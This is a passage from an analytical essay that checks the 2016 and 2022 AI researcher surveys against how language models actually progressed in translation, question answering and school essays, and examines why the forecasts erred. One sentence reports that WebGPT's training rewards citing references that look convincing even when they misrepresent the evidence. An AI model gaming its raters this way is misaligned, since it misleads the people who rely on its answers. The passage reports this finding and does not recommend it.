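The survey's main translation milestone covers only popular languages, so machines' results in small languages, which are still poor, don't count against it. In Icelandic in 2025, the agency's translation scored about ten points higher than the best machine's. Kocmi and colleagues call the machine translations into Maasai, spoken in Kenya, largely unusable, and systems often wrote Swahili instead. The human translation also scored under 10, and the raters barely agreed with each other, so the Maasai scores may reflect problems with the rating as much as the quality of the machine translations.

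The two harder milestones in the survey concern languages that are new to the machine. Levermore marked both as unmet in early 2023. The first is to translate a newly discovered language as well as a team of experts, using one bilingual document. The nearest experiment used Kalamang, a language of Indonesia with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence online. In *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (2023), Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues gave language models a grammar, a word list and some translated sentences. On a measure of overlap with correct translations, the best model scored 44.7 into English and 45.8 into Kalamang. A person who had studied the same materials scored 51.6 and 57.0. In early 2024 Google reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro translated into Kalamang about as well as that person.

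The explanations of a language in a grammar book, which a bilingual document lacks, may matter less than they seem to. *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (Aycock et al., 2024) found that nearly all the benefit came from the book's translated example sentences. But matching one learner is a much lower bar than matching a team of experts, so this milestone remains unmet on the public evidence. The forecasts for it were 2033 (aggregate) and 2036 (median), so it could still arrive early.

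The median and aggregate forecasts for the other hard milestone, learning to translate speech from subtitled films, were both 2026. Nobody seems to have published a test of it in that form, so it has no resolution date.

### When machines met the survey's standard

The earliest defensible date for the main milestone is late 2022, when ChatGPT became available, because earlier systems had matched people only on particular types of text or in particular languages. The 2022 date relies on informal tests, and a judge who wants a direct comparison with human translators would choose March 2023, when GPT-4 was released.

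March 2023 is the best single estimate for the translation milestone, because GPT-4 performed about as well as junior translators in a comparison that covered only a few languages. The latest defensible date is mid-2025, when machines matched or beat professional agencies on several kinds of difficult text in most of the WMT contest's language pairs. Choosing a later date would mean holding machines to a professional standard.

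| Forecast from 2016 for an even chance | If met in late 2022 | If met in March 2023 | If met in mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median, mid-2023 | about half a year too late | a few months too late | two years too early |
| Aggregate, mid-2024 | a year and a half too late | just over a year too late | one year too early |

Both forecasts fall inside the range. The fixed-years group did worse: its median date for an even chance was mid-2026, at least a year later than any of these dates. The survey's definition of "feasible" could move all three dates earlier by a year or more. A one-year shift would make the range late 2021 to mid-2024, with the median forecast still inside it and the aggregate forecast at its very end.

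## Answering questions and writing essays, 2019 to 2023

The language models that broadened machine translation could also answer questions and write essays. The 2016 survey listed three milestones for answering questions and one for writing a school history essay. OpenAI's models probably reached all four between late 2021 and mid-2023. A later date is also defensible for two of the question-answering milestones, because their wording was stricter than the standard most people had in mind when they first tried ChatGPT.

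### What the question tasks required

For factoid and open-ended questions, Grace and colleagues required a machine to find its answers on the internet and to beat an expert with internet access. One of their factoid examples was how many species of lizard live in Great Britain. The answer depends on whether introduced species count, which a reptile expert would know to mention.

This standard leaves a machine little room to be more accurate, because an expert with a search engine seldom gets an easily googled question wrong. A machine could be faster or explain things more clearly, but the survey didn't specify whether either would count as better.

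The task for questions without a definite answer was much easier. A machine only had to give "good answers", without having to beat an expert or search the web. The examples included what causes the demographic transition (the fall in death rates and then birth rates as countries develop) and how safe it is to see a chiropractor. A decent summary of the evidence, including the disagreements, would be enough.

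### From predicting words to following instructions

In 2016, a team that wanted a machine to answer questions would usually build a system for that purpose and train it on questions paired with answers. OpenAI instead trained a single neural network to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, across a huge collection of text. The network assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training then adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, so that the token that actually came next would have had a higher probability. For a passage of N tokens, the quantity that training reduces is the loss:

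L = −(1/N) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here p is the probability the network assigned to the token xₜ, given all the earlier tokens. The 2016 Google model that was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 30 words had a loss of about 3.4 per word, the natural logarithm of 30.

This formula has no term for facts or essays, but a network will be better at continuing a sentence about the poison in oleander if it has learned the poison's name, and better at continuing half an essay if it has learned how essays develop an argument. OpenAI scaled up the method with GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020. The largest version of GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters.

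The benefits of scale were partly predictable. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes fitting the curve L(C) = aCᵇ + c, where C is the computing power used in training, to the losses of much smaller models. The curve accurately predicted GPT-4's loss before training had finished. But a forecast of the loss doesn't show when a model will write a good school essay, and OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict.

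A model trained only to continue text is awkward to use. If someone gives it an essay title, it might write the essay, or it might add more titles, because either could plausibly come next. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, which OpenAI researchers published in March 2022, describes a remedy. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) left GPT-3's architecture unchanged and trained it further in three steps:

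1. People wrote good responses to a range of requests, and the model learned to imitate them.
2. People compared pairs of the model's own responses, and a second network, the reward model, learned to predict which one they would prefer.
3. The main model practised on more requests, and training reinforced the responses that the reward model scored highly.

A reward model gives each response a score r. In a common version of the method, the predicted chance that people will prefer response A to response B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). The chance is 50% when the scores are equal and about 73% when A scores one point higher.

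OpenAI found that GPT-4 did equally well on multiple-choice exam questions before and after the training on human feedback, so its knowledge came mainly from predicting text. The feedback training made that knowledge easier to use. People could ask for an essay of a certain length on a certain subject and usually get one.

### A machine and people with the same browser

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) ran an experiment close to the survey's open-ended task. They gave GPT-3 a text-only web browser, which it could use to search Bing, follow links, scroll, look for a phrase on a page and save quotations. When it stopped browsing, it wrote an answer with references, based on the passages it had saved.

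The team first recorded about 6,200 examples of people answering questions with the same browser, and trained the model to imitate them. They then collected about 21,500 comparisons between pairs of answers and trained a reward model on most of them. For each new question, the best version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers and submitted the one with the highest predicted rating. Raters preferred these selected answers to the same model's unselected answers 68% of the time.

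Most of the questions came from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", where people ask for paragraph-length explanations. Raters preferred WebGPT's answers to those of people using the same browser 56% of the time, with ties counted as half, and to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. The equivalent figure for an earlier system against Reddit answers was 23%.

The people in the 56% comparison were contractors rather than experts on the topics, so they had to look up things a specialist would already know. Most had at least an undergraduate degree, and they spent about 15 minutes on each question. They also had to use an unfamiliar browser, and the team had removed Reddit and Quora from its search results.

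The raters judged whether reliable references or common knowledge supported each claim, but did not check the answers independently. Nakano and colleagues noted that this method rewards a model for choosing references that look convincing, even if they misrepresent the evidence as a whole. So the result shows that in late 2021 a machine could research ordinary questions and explain the answers about as well as an educated person, but not that it could beat an expert.

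WebGPT was less impressive on short factual questions. A version without the selection step correctly answered 69.5% of the questions in a trivia test, while GPT-3 without the browser answered 58.7%. On the questions that overlapped least with the test's training examples, WebGPT got 52.4% right and GPT-3 got 39.0%. These figures understate WebGPT's ability, because the scoring accepted only exact matches and the team blocked trivia websites. Even so, an expert with a search engine would presumably do much better on easy questions.

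The team also tested WebGPT on questions based on popular misconceptions. Its answers were true 75% of the time, and both true and informative 54% of the time, better than GPT-3 but worse than people. When asked whether dreaming of doing something and making a wish leads to success, it answered that the power of thought can make a wish come true. It had found a web page that supported the claim and did not detect that the page was unreliable.

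### ChatGPT and invented facts

ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, used the same combination of text prediction and human feedback. It was free, handled almost any subject and let users ask follow-up questions. In an early comparison by Guo and colleagues, raters found its answers more helpful than people's slightly more than half the time, according to *A large-scale comparison of human-written versus ChatGPT-generated essays* (Herbold, Hautli-Janisz and colleagues, 2023).

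Read literally, though, the survey's first two question tasks required a machine to find its answers on the internet. ChatGPT couldn't search the web when it launched, so by that standard it was a step back from WebGPT. A lenient judge could still accept it because it had been trained on a large part of the internet. Levermore counted all three question tasks as met by February 2023, and Alexander dated all three to 2022.

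A more serious problem is that language models invent facts. Training on text rewards plausible continuations, and a false date or a made-up book title can be as plausible as a real one. The first versions of ChatGPT often listed references that did not exist. GPT-4 still invented facts, and OpenAI advised users to take great care when accuracy mattered.

How much this counts against the milestones depends on what "better than an expert" means. Suppose an expert with a search engine gets 98 out of 100 easy questions right, and a chatbot gets 95 right but answers in seconds and explains its answers more clearly. Most users might prefer the chatbot, even though it makes two and a half times as many errors and states its wrong answers as confidently as its right ones. Accuracy is nearly all that matters for a question like which substance makes oleander poisonous, so the expert does better there.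 A clear explanation may matter more than a few points of accuracy for a question like why the lights dim when the microwave goes on.

Invented facts matter less for the task on questions without definite answers, because a good answer is mostly a fair account of several views, though even one invented study would spoil it.

WebGPT outperformed plain GPT-3 on trivia questions, which suggests that giving models access to the web reduces the problem. By 2025, *Education and Training Assessment and Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for educators, described invented references mainly as a fault of older versions of ChatGPT and said that real-time web searches had since reduced them.

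A small check from 2026 supports the same conclusion. *Can I Do Better Than AI* compared a medical student's literature review with a 3,260-word one by GPT-4o, a model from 2024. All 42 references in GPT-4o's review were correct. That is a large improvement on the early reports, but 42 references from one essay can't establish a low error rate. If each reference had a 7% chance of being wrong, all 42 would still be correct about one time in twenty. A real reference also doesn't guarantee that the sentence citing it is true.

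### Essay grades before GPT-4

The survey's example of a school essay question was how the whaling industry affected the industrial revolution. Such an essay needs facts as well as fluent prose, but only at the level of a pupil who has studied the subject.

GPT-3 fell slightly short of the high grades that the survey required. The Next Web's *Who writes better essays* (2021) describes a trial by EduRef, an education website. A panel of professors set assignments in US history, research methods, creative writing and law, then graded anonymous papers by GPT-3 and by students and recent graduates. GPT-3 got a B-minus for its history essay, on American exceptionalism, and the two human writers got a B and a C-plus. Boing Boing's *This AI neural network writes college essays better than students* (2021) reports these grades, though its title overstates them. The history result is based on only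 three papers, and EduRef had lightly edited GPT-3's text.

Teachers who tried GPT-3 themselves were less positive. In August 2022, three months before ChatGPT's release, Education Week (2022) reported that Lauralyn Taylor, a Detroit high-school teacher with 21 years of experience, had tested GPT-3. She found its writing often generic and lacking most of the skills she looks for in students' work.

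Opinions of ChatGPT's essays varied widely in the first months. Dan Gillmor, who teaches journalism at Arizona State University, gave it a common assignment and told reporters that it would have earned "a good grade", according to Futurism. A high-school teacher who marked two of its history essays gave them 9 out of 20 or lower. In another experiment, someone picked the best of its paragraphs for a university essay on social policy, which narrowly passed with a mark of 53.

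These results are hard to compare. Each grader read one or two essays and usually knew that a machine had written the text, which could make the grading harsher or more generous. The quality of an essay also depended a lot on the request. Asking for an essay on whaling would produce a bland overview, while asking for a thesis, specific evidence and a counterargument would produce something closer to what teachers reward.

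Levermore therefore marked the essay milestone as unmet in February 2023, reasoning that if ChatGPT could get high marks in school, someone would have submitted one of its essays and publicised the grade. This argument was fair three months after the release, but weak, because a pupil who had done so had good reason to keep quiet. In later discussion, Levermore accepted that an essay by the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine was good enough, though it had appeared too late for the scoring.

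### GPT-4's exam results

OpenAI tested GPT-4 on Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which American high-school students take for college credit, and on the writing section of the GRE, an exam for applicants to graduate school. The AP history and English exams all include essays. AP scores run from 1 to 5, and GRE writing scores from 0 to 6.

| Exam | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 without images | GPT-4 with images |
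|---|---|---|---|
| AP US History | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| AP World History | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| AP English Language | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| AP English Literature | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| GRE Writing | 4 | 4 | 4 |

GPT-4 scored a 5 in US History, which placed it in about the top 11% of candidates. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, had already scored a 4 in both history exams. GPT-4 scored higher only when it was given the exam's images, so the higher score is not evidence that it wrote better essays.

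Both models scored a 2 in English Literature, which put them somewhere between the 8th and 22nd percentiles. This doesn't rule out the milestone, because the survey asked only about history, and literature essays depend on close reading of a particular passage. But the English scores suggest that the models' essays were far from uniformly good, which is a reason not to read too much into the history scores.

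OpenAI published only the combined score for each exam, so strong answers to the multiple-choice questions may have made up for mediocre essays. Herbold and colleagues also objected that the company had graded its own product, that only one or two contractors marked the written answers, and that the model had received a template and an example of a good human essay.

### Teachers compare students with ChatGPT

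Herbold and colleagues ran a larger and more independent test. They took 90 topics, such as whether schools should teach students to cooperate or to compete, from an online forum where high-school students post English essays for feedback. For each topic they had one student's essay, and they asked the March 2023 versions of ChatGPT, with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, to each write an essay of about 200 words, without examples or further instructions.

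The graders were 111 German secondary-school teachers. Each received six essays at random, without being told who or what had written them, and scored them from 0 to 6 on seven criteria. Most essays got two or three ratings. These are the average scores on three of the criteria and overall:

| Criterion | Students | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic and completeness | 3.58 | 4.24 | 4.54 |
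| Logic and composition | 3.64 | 4.29 | 4.64 |
| Language mastery | 3.90 | 5.03 | 5.25 |
| All seven criteria | 3.69 | 4.36 | 4.68 |

Essays by both models scored higher than the students' on every criterion, and all of these differences were statistically significant. GPT-4's average scores were higher than GPT-3.5's on every criterion, but the difference was significant on only three. The machine essays averaged about 250 words, compared with 339 for the students', so length does not explain their higher scores.

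The students were not native English speakers, which gave the machines an important advantage and probably explains part of the large gap in language mastery. But it explains less of the gap in logic, and the students were probably more motivated than average, since they had chosen to seek advice from native speakers on the forum.

The teachers may also have guessed which essays came from ChatGPT. They were attending a course about it and had just heard a lecture on how it works, and they could have noticed that every ChatGPT essay began its last section with "In conclusion".

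The choice of topics is a bigger limitation for the survey's milestone. An essay on cooperation and competition needs arguments but hardly any facts, so Herbold and colleagues did not consider invented facts a problem in this setting. An essay on whaling would have left more room for invented facts. The study is strong evidence that ChatGPT could organise and write a school essay by March 2023, and the AP results make it likely that it could also supply enough historical facts.

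Later tests used harder assignments. Slow Boring's *ChatGPT goes to Harvard* describes how Maya Bodnick, a Harvard student, had GPT-4 write seven essays for first-year courses and told the graders that either Bodnick or GPT-4 might have written each one. The Decoder's *GPT 4 passes first Harvard semester in humanities and social sciences experiment* lists the grades as three As, an A-minus, a B, a B-minus and a pass. One assignment, on presidential government in Latin America, was close to a history essay. Bodnick combined several responses to reach the required lengths and asked the graders to ignore the missing citations. Ignoring missing citations is generous at a university, but a school history essay often needs none.

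In *AI-generated Essays* (2024), trained raters for the GRE, a test for graduate school applicants, scored 200 essays from each of several models without knowing that any were written by machines. The models' average scores were between 4 (competent) and 5 (thoughtful and well developed) out of 6, and models from 2024 generally did better than those from 2023.

Researchers at the University of Reading in England secretly submitted ChatGPT's exam answers alongside real students' answers. The markers gave ChatGPT's answers grades as high as the students' or higher and almost never flagged them as suspicious, according to *Education and Training Assessment and Artificial Intelligence*.

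### Plagiarism detectors and AI detectors

A plagiarism detector compares an essay with a database of existing texts and flags passages that match. Language models normally compose new sentences, so the software usually finds no match. Within days of ChatGPT's release, History News Network's *How Freaked Out Should Professors Be About Artificial Intelligence Language Tech?* said that ChatGPT's text was different for each request and wouldn't trigger a detector. A model can reproduce passages that appeared many times in its training data, but this is rare in an ordinary school essay. GPT-3 could probably have passed the plagiarism test by 2020, so the grade was the harder condition.

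AI detectors, which spread after ChatGPT's release, use patterns in the wording to estimate whether a machine wrote a text, even if none of it is copied. These detectors have a poor reputation, but *Education and Training Assessment and Artificial Intelligence* rates them as quite effective on text that comes straight from tools like ChatGPT.

The dates below ignore AI detectors. The survey's condition refers to "plagiarism detectors", which in 2016 meant software that looks for copying, and respondents had no reason to imagine anything else. Someone could argue that the condition should also cover AI detectors, on the grounds that it was there to make sure a school would accept the essay as a pupil's own work. An unedited ChatGPT essay would then often fail it.

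### Dates for the four milestones

| Milestone | Earliest defensible date | Best single estimate | Latest defensible date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factoid questions | November 2022 | early 2023 | 2025 |
| Open-ended questions | December 2021 | early 2023 | 2025 |
| Questions without definite answers | December 2021 | November 2022 | March 2023 |
| High-school history essay | November 2022 | March 2023 | mid-2023 |

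The dates for the first two tasks are the least certain because they are not based on a direct comparison between a machine and experts searching the web. The earliest date for open-ended questions is when OpenAI published WebGPT, but this date assumes that educated contractors are a fair substitute for experts. WebGPT's trivia scores were too low to justify the same date for factoid questions. Early 2023 is the best estimate for both tasks because Microsoft then connected Bing's live search to an early version of GPT-4, a much stronger model. Someone who puts accuracy first could choose 2025 instead, because by then search had made made-up claims less common.

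For questions without definite answers, the milestone could reasonably be dated as early as WebGPT, whose answers beat top-voted Reddit answers. It is hard to argue that machines' answers were not yet good by March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4.

ChatGPT's release is the earliest plausible date for the essay milestone, given GPT-3.5's scores in the history exams and the praise from some professors. March 2023 is better supported because Herbold and colleagues generated their essays and OpenAI published GPT-4's exam results that month. If the standard is high grades from instructors on assignments from real courses, the date is mid-2023, when the Harvard trial took place. As with translation, the survey's definition of "feasible" could move any of these dates earlier by a year or more.

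### One method behind all four

The same general OpenAI models wrote essays and answered all three kinds of question, and they reached the survey's translation standard for all four tasks at about the same time. Researchers had expected a different order. In 2016 the median respondent expected machines to master factoid questions by 2021 and the other two kinds of question only by 2026. That made sense when the most advanced work in the field was finding a phrase in a text. But a model that learns by predicting text is better at writing a fluent paragraph than at answering a question that depends on a single exact fact. WebGPT matched people on long explanations while it still missed nearly a third of trivia questions.

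If the four milestones had required four separate inventions, four accurate forecasts would be fairly strong evidence of skill. But one invention was enough, so a researcher would have been right or wrong about all four depending on whether they happened to expect it at the right time. The question and essay milestones are therefore much weaker evidence of the panel's skill than four independent tests would be, and adding translation doesn't help much.

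## The 2022 survey, ChatGPT and the first scorecards

In the summer of 2022, AI Impacts asked 738 researchers, nearly all of them new, the same questions as in 2016. The survey closed on 3 August, and OpenAI released ChatGPT less than four months later. Many of the language forecasts were therefore tested almost at once, and the 2022 panel proved much less accurate than the 2016 panel had seemed.

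### Language forecasts just before ChatGPT

The table shows the median forecasts, as Alexander lists them, for when each task would have a 50% chance of being feasible. The number of years from the survey is in brackets.

| Task | 2016 panel | 2022 panel |
|---|---|---|
| High-school history essay | 2023 (7) | 2025 (3) |
| Factoid questions | 2021 (5) | 2026–27 (4.5) |
| Open-ended questions | 2026 (10) | 2027 (5) |
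| Questions without definite answers | 2026 (10) | 2032 (10) |
| Translation | 2023 (7) | 2027 (5) |
| Phone banking | 2022 (6) | 2027 (5) |
| Transcription | 2026 (10) | 2027 (5) |
| Reading aloud | 2026 (10) | 2027 (5) |
| Bestseller | 2046 (30) | 2032 (10) |

Every date except the bestseller's moved later. Comparing the 2022 medians with the aggregate forecasts from 2016 would hide some of these shifts. The aggregate date for the essay was 2026, so the 2022 median of 2025 would look a year earlier.

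OpenAI's models probably did the first five tasks between November 2022 and March 2023. GPT-4, the later of the two models, came out about nine months after the survey opened, within the year that the definition of "feasible" allows. So the right answer to "how many years until" was arguably zero for all five tasks, while the median forecasts ranged from 3 to 10 years.

Researchers outside OpenAI couldn't have known about GPT-4, but they could base their forecasts on OpenAI's earlier work. GPT-3 had been public for two years, and OpenAI had published WebGPT and its method for training models to follow instructions before the survey began.

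### Ten milestones met and nine expected

On 1 March 2023, Levermore, of the research group Rethink Priorities, published a scorecard for the 2016 forecasts. It covers all 32 tasks and uses the medians from the fixed-probabilities framing. Levermore judged that machines had publicly done 10 of the tasks, and was 90% confident that the true number was between 7 and 15.

To estimate how many tasks the panel had expected machines to do within five and a half years, Levermore checked the probability it had given each one. The panel gave one task a probability of at least 90%, seven between 50% and 89%, twenty between 10% and 49%, and four below 10%. Those ranges imply an expected total of between 6 and 17 tasks, and Levermore's rough estimate was 9.

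The Brier score was 0.21. Levermore rounded each chance down to 50% or 10%, the nearest figure in the survey question, and rounded anything lower up to 10%. The calculation can be rebuilt from the published medians:

| Chance after rounding | Tasks | Done by February 2023 | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 7 | 3 | 7 × 0.25 = 1.75 |
| 10% | 24 | 6 | 6 × 0.81 + 18 × 0.01 = 5.04 |

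The errors add up to 6.80, and dividing by 32 gives 0.21. About 70% of the total comes from the six tasks that machines did sooner than the panel had thought likely. These were transcription, open-ended questions, questions without definite answers, writing simple Python code, explaining a machine's moves in a game, and building a 3D scene from a video. The four tasks that the panel had given an even chance but machines had not done were playing three kinds of video game and folding laundry.

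The totals of 10 and 9 are therefore close because errors in opposite directions offset each other. Levermore noted that AI had moved faster than the panel expected in text and code, and slower in games and robotics. The total is a poor guide to how well the panel forecast language.

Levermore also tested whether a more cautious or a bolder panel would have scored better. Making every predicted wait 1.5 times longer gave a score of about 0.27, and making every wait 1.5 times shorter gave 0.29. With a factor of 1.2, the scores were 0.25 for longer waits and 0.24 for shorter ones. The panel thus seems to have judged the overall pace well, though the test is sensitive to the deadline. Five of the medians were 5 or 5.5 years, so even a small delay moves all five past the limit of five and a half years.

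It is less clear that the panel knew which tasks would come first. When Levermore shuffled the forecasts at random among the tasks, the score was 0.31, much worse than the real one. But that was one unlucky shuffle, and the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27. A forecaster who gave every task a 31% chance, the share that machines had in fact done, would also have scored 0.21. The panel did know something about the order, since machines had done half of the eight tasks it rated at 50% or more and a quarter of the rest. But its overconfidence about the rest cancelled out the benefit.

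The score also depends on a few disputed verdicts. Levermore first published a score of 0.19, then raised it to 0.21 after changing the verdicts on the game StarCraft and on explaining game moves. When a reader argued that ChatGPT could already write a good school essay, Levermore calculated that counting the essay milestone as met would give 0.21, apparently starting from the older score. Making the same change to the final verdicts gives 0.24, barely better than forecasting 50% every time.

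This change makes the panel look worse, even though its median date for the essay was 2023, because the scoring stopped at five and a half years. At that point the panel still gave the essay a chance below 50%, which the rounding turned into 10%, so a forecast that was right to within a year would have counted as a serious miss. Levermore acknowledged that the rounding was unfair to the panel and estimated that it and a related shortcut had raised the Brier score by 5–10%.

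### Six too early, six too late

In a scorecard published in June 2023, Alexander estimated the year machines first did each task and compared it with the median forecast. Three judges ruled on at least some of the cases.

The two scorecards agree on 31 of the 32 tasks, but they are not independent, because Alexander had commented on a draft of Levermore's post. They disagree on the essay, which Levermore marked as unmet and Alexander dated to 2023, the same year as the 2016 median. Much of this disagreement is due to timing, since GPT-4 was released between the two scorecards and Levermore later said that it probably met the standard. The first version of ChatGPT was more borderline. A reader of Levermore's post asked it for a 1,200-word essay on the survey's own example, the whaling industry and the industrial revolution, and a history teacher gave the result 5 out of 9, which in Britain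 is a strong pass for pupils aged 14 to 16, but not a high grade.

By Alexander's count, the 2016 medians were too early for six tasks and too late for six. The dates in the table differ slightly: machines did six tasks before the median date, but were late on, or had yet to do, seven or eight others, depending on whether half a year counts as a miss. Either way, the panel showed no strong lean towards optimism or pessimism. Only one task, beating the best players of the video game Angry Birds, was still not done by the date the panel had given a 90% chance of meeting.

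Alexander scored the 2022 panel in the same way and got a very different result. He listed nine tasks that machines had done, and all nine came earlier than the panel's median forecasts. The panel had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of happening that early. The list leaves out transcription and the 3D scene, which Alexander had marked as done when scoring the 2016 panel. The 2022 panel's median for both was 2027, so if they were included, all eleven tasks would have come earlier than the medians.

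The timing guaranteed that all nine resolved tasks would be early. The earliest of the 2022 medians was 2024, so in June 2023 a task could be early or unresolved, but not late. A perfectly calibrated panel's resolved tasks would all have been early too, but there would have been fewer of them.

The eight tasks that beat their 10% dates are better evidence. If a panel is well calibrated, about three of 32 tasks should do so on average. But machines had already done three of the nine tasks before the survey began. Without those, at least five of the remaining 29 beat their 10% dates, when about three would be expected. That excess is smaller, and ChatGPT alone might account for all of it, since the judges credited it with five tasks. Two of those rulings also look generous. One was for explaining a machine's moves in any computer game that machines play well, and the other was for learning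 to sort lists much longer than any in the training data.

The errors on individual tasks are harder to excuse. The 2022 panel expected the three question-answering tasks to take 4.5, 5 and 10 years, but ChatGPT arrived within months. The panel also predicted the order of the tasks poorly. Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the predicted order and the actual one.

### How far the dates should have moved

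Between 2016 and 2022, the median forecast date moved later for 27 of the 32 tasks. The typical delay was three years, but the average was only about one year because the dates for three tasks moved much earlier: proving publishable theorems by 29 years, matching the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest by 24, and writing a bestseller by 14.

Forecasts can slip without the forecaster having made a mistake. If a forecaster gives a range of dates for an event and the early ones pass without it, the middle of the remaining range is later than before. For translation, the 2016 medians were 3, 7 and 15 years for chances of 10%, 50% and 90%. Drawing straight lines between those points gives a 40% chance of success within six years. If machines still couldn't do the task by then, the new midpoint is where the original curve reaches 70%, halfway through the remaining 60%. That is 11 years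 after the survey, or 2027, the same date the 2022 panel gave.

The same calculation for the other tasks gives these dates:

| Task | 2016 median | Date implied if still undone in 2022 | 2022 median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 2023 | 2027 | 2027 |
| Open-ended questions | 2026 | 2027 | 2027 |
| History essay | 2023 | 2027 | 2025 |
| Factoid questions | 2021 | 2025 | 2026–27 |
| Questions without definite answers | 2026 | 2028 | 2032 |

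The calculation is rough because it treats the medians of many people's answers as one person's beliefs. Still, it suggests that much of the slip in these dates follows from the assumption that machines couldn't yet do the tasks. It doesn't explain why the panel assumed this, or why six years of progress in language models didn't bring the dates forward. Only the essay's date was clearly earlier than the one a forecaster with no news would have given.

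### A customary distance

Alexander suggests that many respondents may have picked a number of years to convey how hard a task sounds, whatever the year, rather than to estimate a date. Alexander compares this to Platt's Law, Charles Platt's observation that forecasts of transformative AI always put it about 30 years away. If a hard but manageable task always sounds six years off, people asked in 2016 will say 2022 and people asked in 2022 will say 2028. If machines do it in 2023, the first group will look prescient and the second foolish, although both reasoned the same way.

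Forecast dates would have slipped by six years between the surveys if every respondent worked like this, and not at all if respondents held on to fixed dates. Alexander reads the actual slip of three years as halfway between the two. But the same slip could come from respondents who sensibly updated their forecasts for a task they thought machines had not yet done, so it is weak evidence for the theory.

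In 2016, 15 of the 32 task medians were exactly ten years. In 2022, 16 were exactly five years and another six were exactly ten. Researchers with detailed views about 32 very different tasks would be unlikely to produce so many identical round numbers. But the most common median fell from ten years to five, so respondents weren't simply giving the same number of years again. Eight of the tasks with a median of ten years in 2016 had a median of five in 2022. The date for HLMI didn't slip either, with Grace and colleagues giving 2061 for the 2016 panel and 2060 for the 2022 panel.

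Tasks that were already near in 2016 fit the theory better. The predicted wait fell from 6 years to 5 for phone banking, from 5.5 to 5 for folding laundry, and from 5 to 4.5 for factoid questions, and it stayed at 5 for sorting long lists. Only five of the 32 medians in 2022 were under four years. Respondents seem to have been reluctant to predict a very short wait, which matters little when a task is several years off but leads to a large error when a lab is about to finish it.

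### Results that respondents had missed

The 2022 panel also gave future dates for milestones that machines had already reached. In 2019 a program called Pluribus beat professional poker players, including a winner of the World Series of Poker, and Alexander's three judges agreed that this met the survey's poker milestone. The 2016 panel's median for that milestone was 2019, but the 2022 panel's was 2027. The 2022 panel also expected machines to group unfamiliar images and write simple Python code in 2025, while Alexander dates both milestones to 2021.

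Ignorance is a natural explanation for the errors, because AI is a wide field and the software assigned tasks at random, so a specialist in medical imaging could easily have been asked about poker. The background notes in the questionnaire were also out of date. In the version that AI Impacts used in 2022, a note on recognising objects from one example begins with "Currently" and cites papers from 2015. But the language tasks had no such notes, so outdated background can't explain the errors on those tasks.

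Every AI researcher had heard of ChatGPT by October 2023, so that year's survey can test whether people had given late dates for the essay only because they didn't know what language models could do. If so, the dates should have become much earlier. In the fixed-probabilities answers that Grace and colleagues compared, the average wait for a 50% chance that AI could write the essay fell by about 1.2 years, which was not statistically significant. Because the surveys were 14 months apart, the expected date hardly moved. The wait for questions without definite answers did fall significantly, by about five years. Ignorance therefore looks like a good explanation for the late dates given for those questions and for poker, but a poor one for the essay.

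### Tasks that sounded unsolved

The wording may have encouraged respondents to assume that machines could not yet do the tasks. The 2022 questionnaire asked "how many years until" each task would be feasible, with a blank for the number and no box for "already feasible". Grace and colleagues kept all the 2016 tasks, whether or not they thought machines had done them, so that the surveys would be comparable, but respondents had no way of knowing this. A researcher who vaguely remembered a poker program might have concluded that the question meant something harder. Respondents could enter zero, and Alexander reports that a few did.

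Alexander argues that this can't be the main explanation. Nobody had done the tasks credited to ChatGPT when the survey ran, so the question about them wasn't misleading, yet the panel still expected them to take between four and ten years.

This is a good argument, but the control group is imperfect because the ChatGPT tasks were probably already feasible under the survey's definition, and GPT-3 and WebGPT could do parts of some of them. Someone who had seen WebGPT answer open-ended questions had the same reason as someone who remembered the poker program to wonder why a survey about the future included the task. The control group does show that respondents could give a date that was far too late without having seen a finished system.

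### A stricter reading of the tasks

The respondents may also have held machines to a higher standard than the graders did, as the survey's wording allows. For factoid questions, a machine had to answer "any" easily googled question better than an expert, so, read literally, one wrong answer would mean failure. The coding task required "concise, efficient, human-readable" code, given only a specification and some examples, and a program that fails on an empty list might not qualify. The poker program Pluribus beat strong players but did not win a tournament.

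Levermore's verdicts support this explanation. After three months' experience of ChatGPT and a close reading of the wording, Levermore still marked the essay and translation milestones as unmet. A respondent who applied the same standard in mid-2022 could reasonably have expected both to be some way off. The explanation would also account for why the essay date barely moved after ChatGPT's release, since researchers who had seen its bland or inaccurate essays might not have expected them to get high grades.

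Among the question-answering tasks, those with the strictest wording had earlier median dates, the opposite of what strict reading should have produced. The two tasks that required a machine to beat an expert had medians of 2026–27 and 2027, while the task that asked only for "good answers" to questions without definite answers had a median of 2032. Respondents seem to have based that forecast on how difficult the subject sounded, since weighing up evidence about chiropractors seems to need more judgement than looking up a poison. This fits the idea that respondents placed milestones a customary distance away better than the idea that they applied a demanding standard.

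The wording and the habit of naming comfortably distant dates were both present in 2016, so neither alone can explain why the second panel did worse. The technology, however, had changed. In 2016 machines were several years from nearly every task on the list, so someone who assumed that a task was unsolved and guessed five to ten years would often have been about right. By 2022 the same approach produced large errors on the language tasks. The 2016 panel's good forecast for the school essay may therefore be partly due to when AI Impacts happened to ask.

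## Conversation, speech and fiction, 2022 to 2026

ChatGPT and GPT-4 made the 2022 panel's dates for essays and question answering look far too late. Of four other language tasks, Alexander counted only transcription as done in June 2023. Phone banking, reading aloud and writing a bestseller still have no firm date.

| Task | When machines could do it | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
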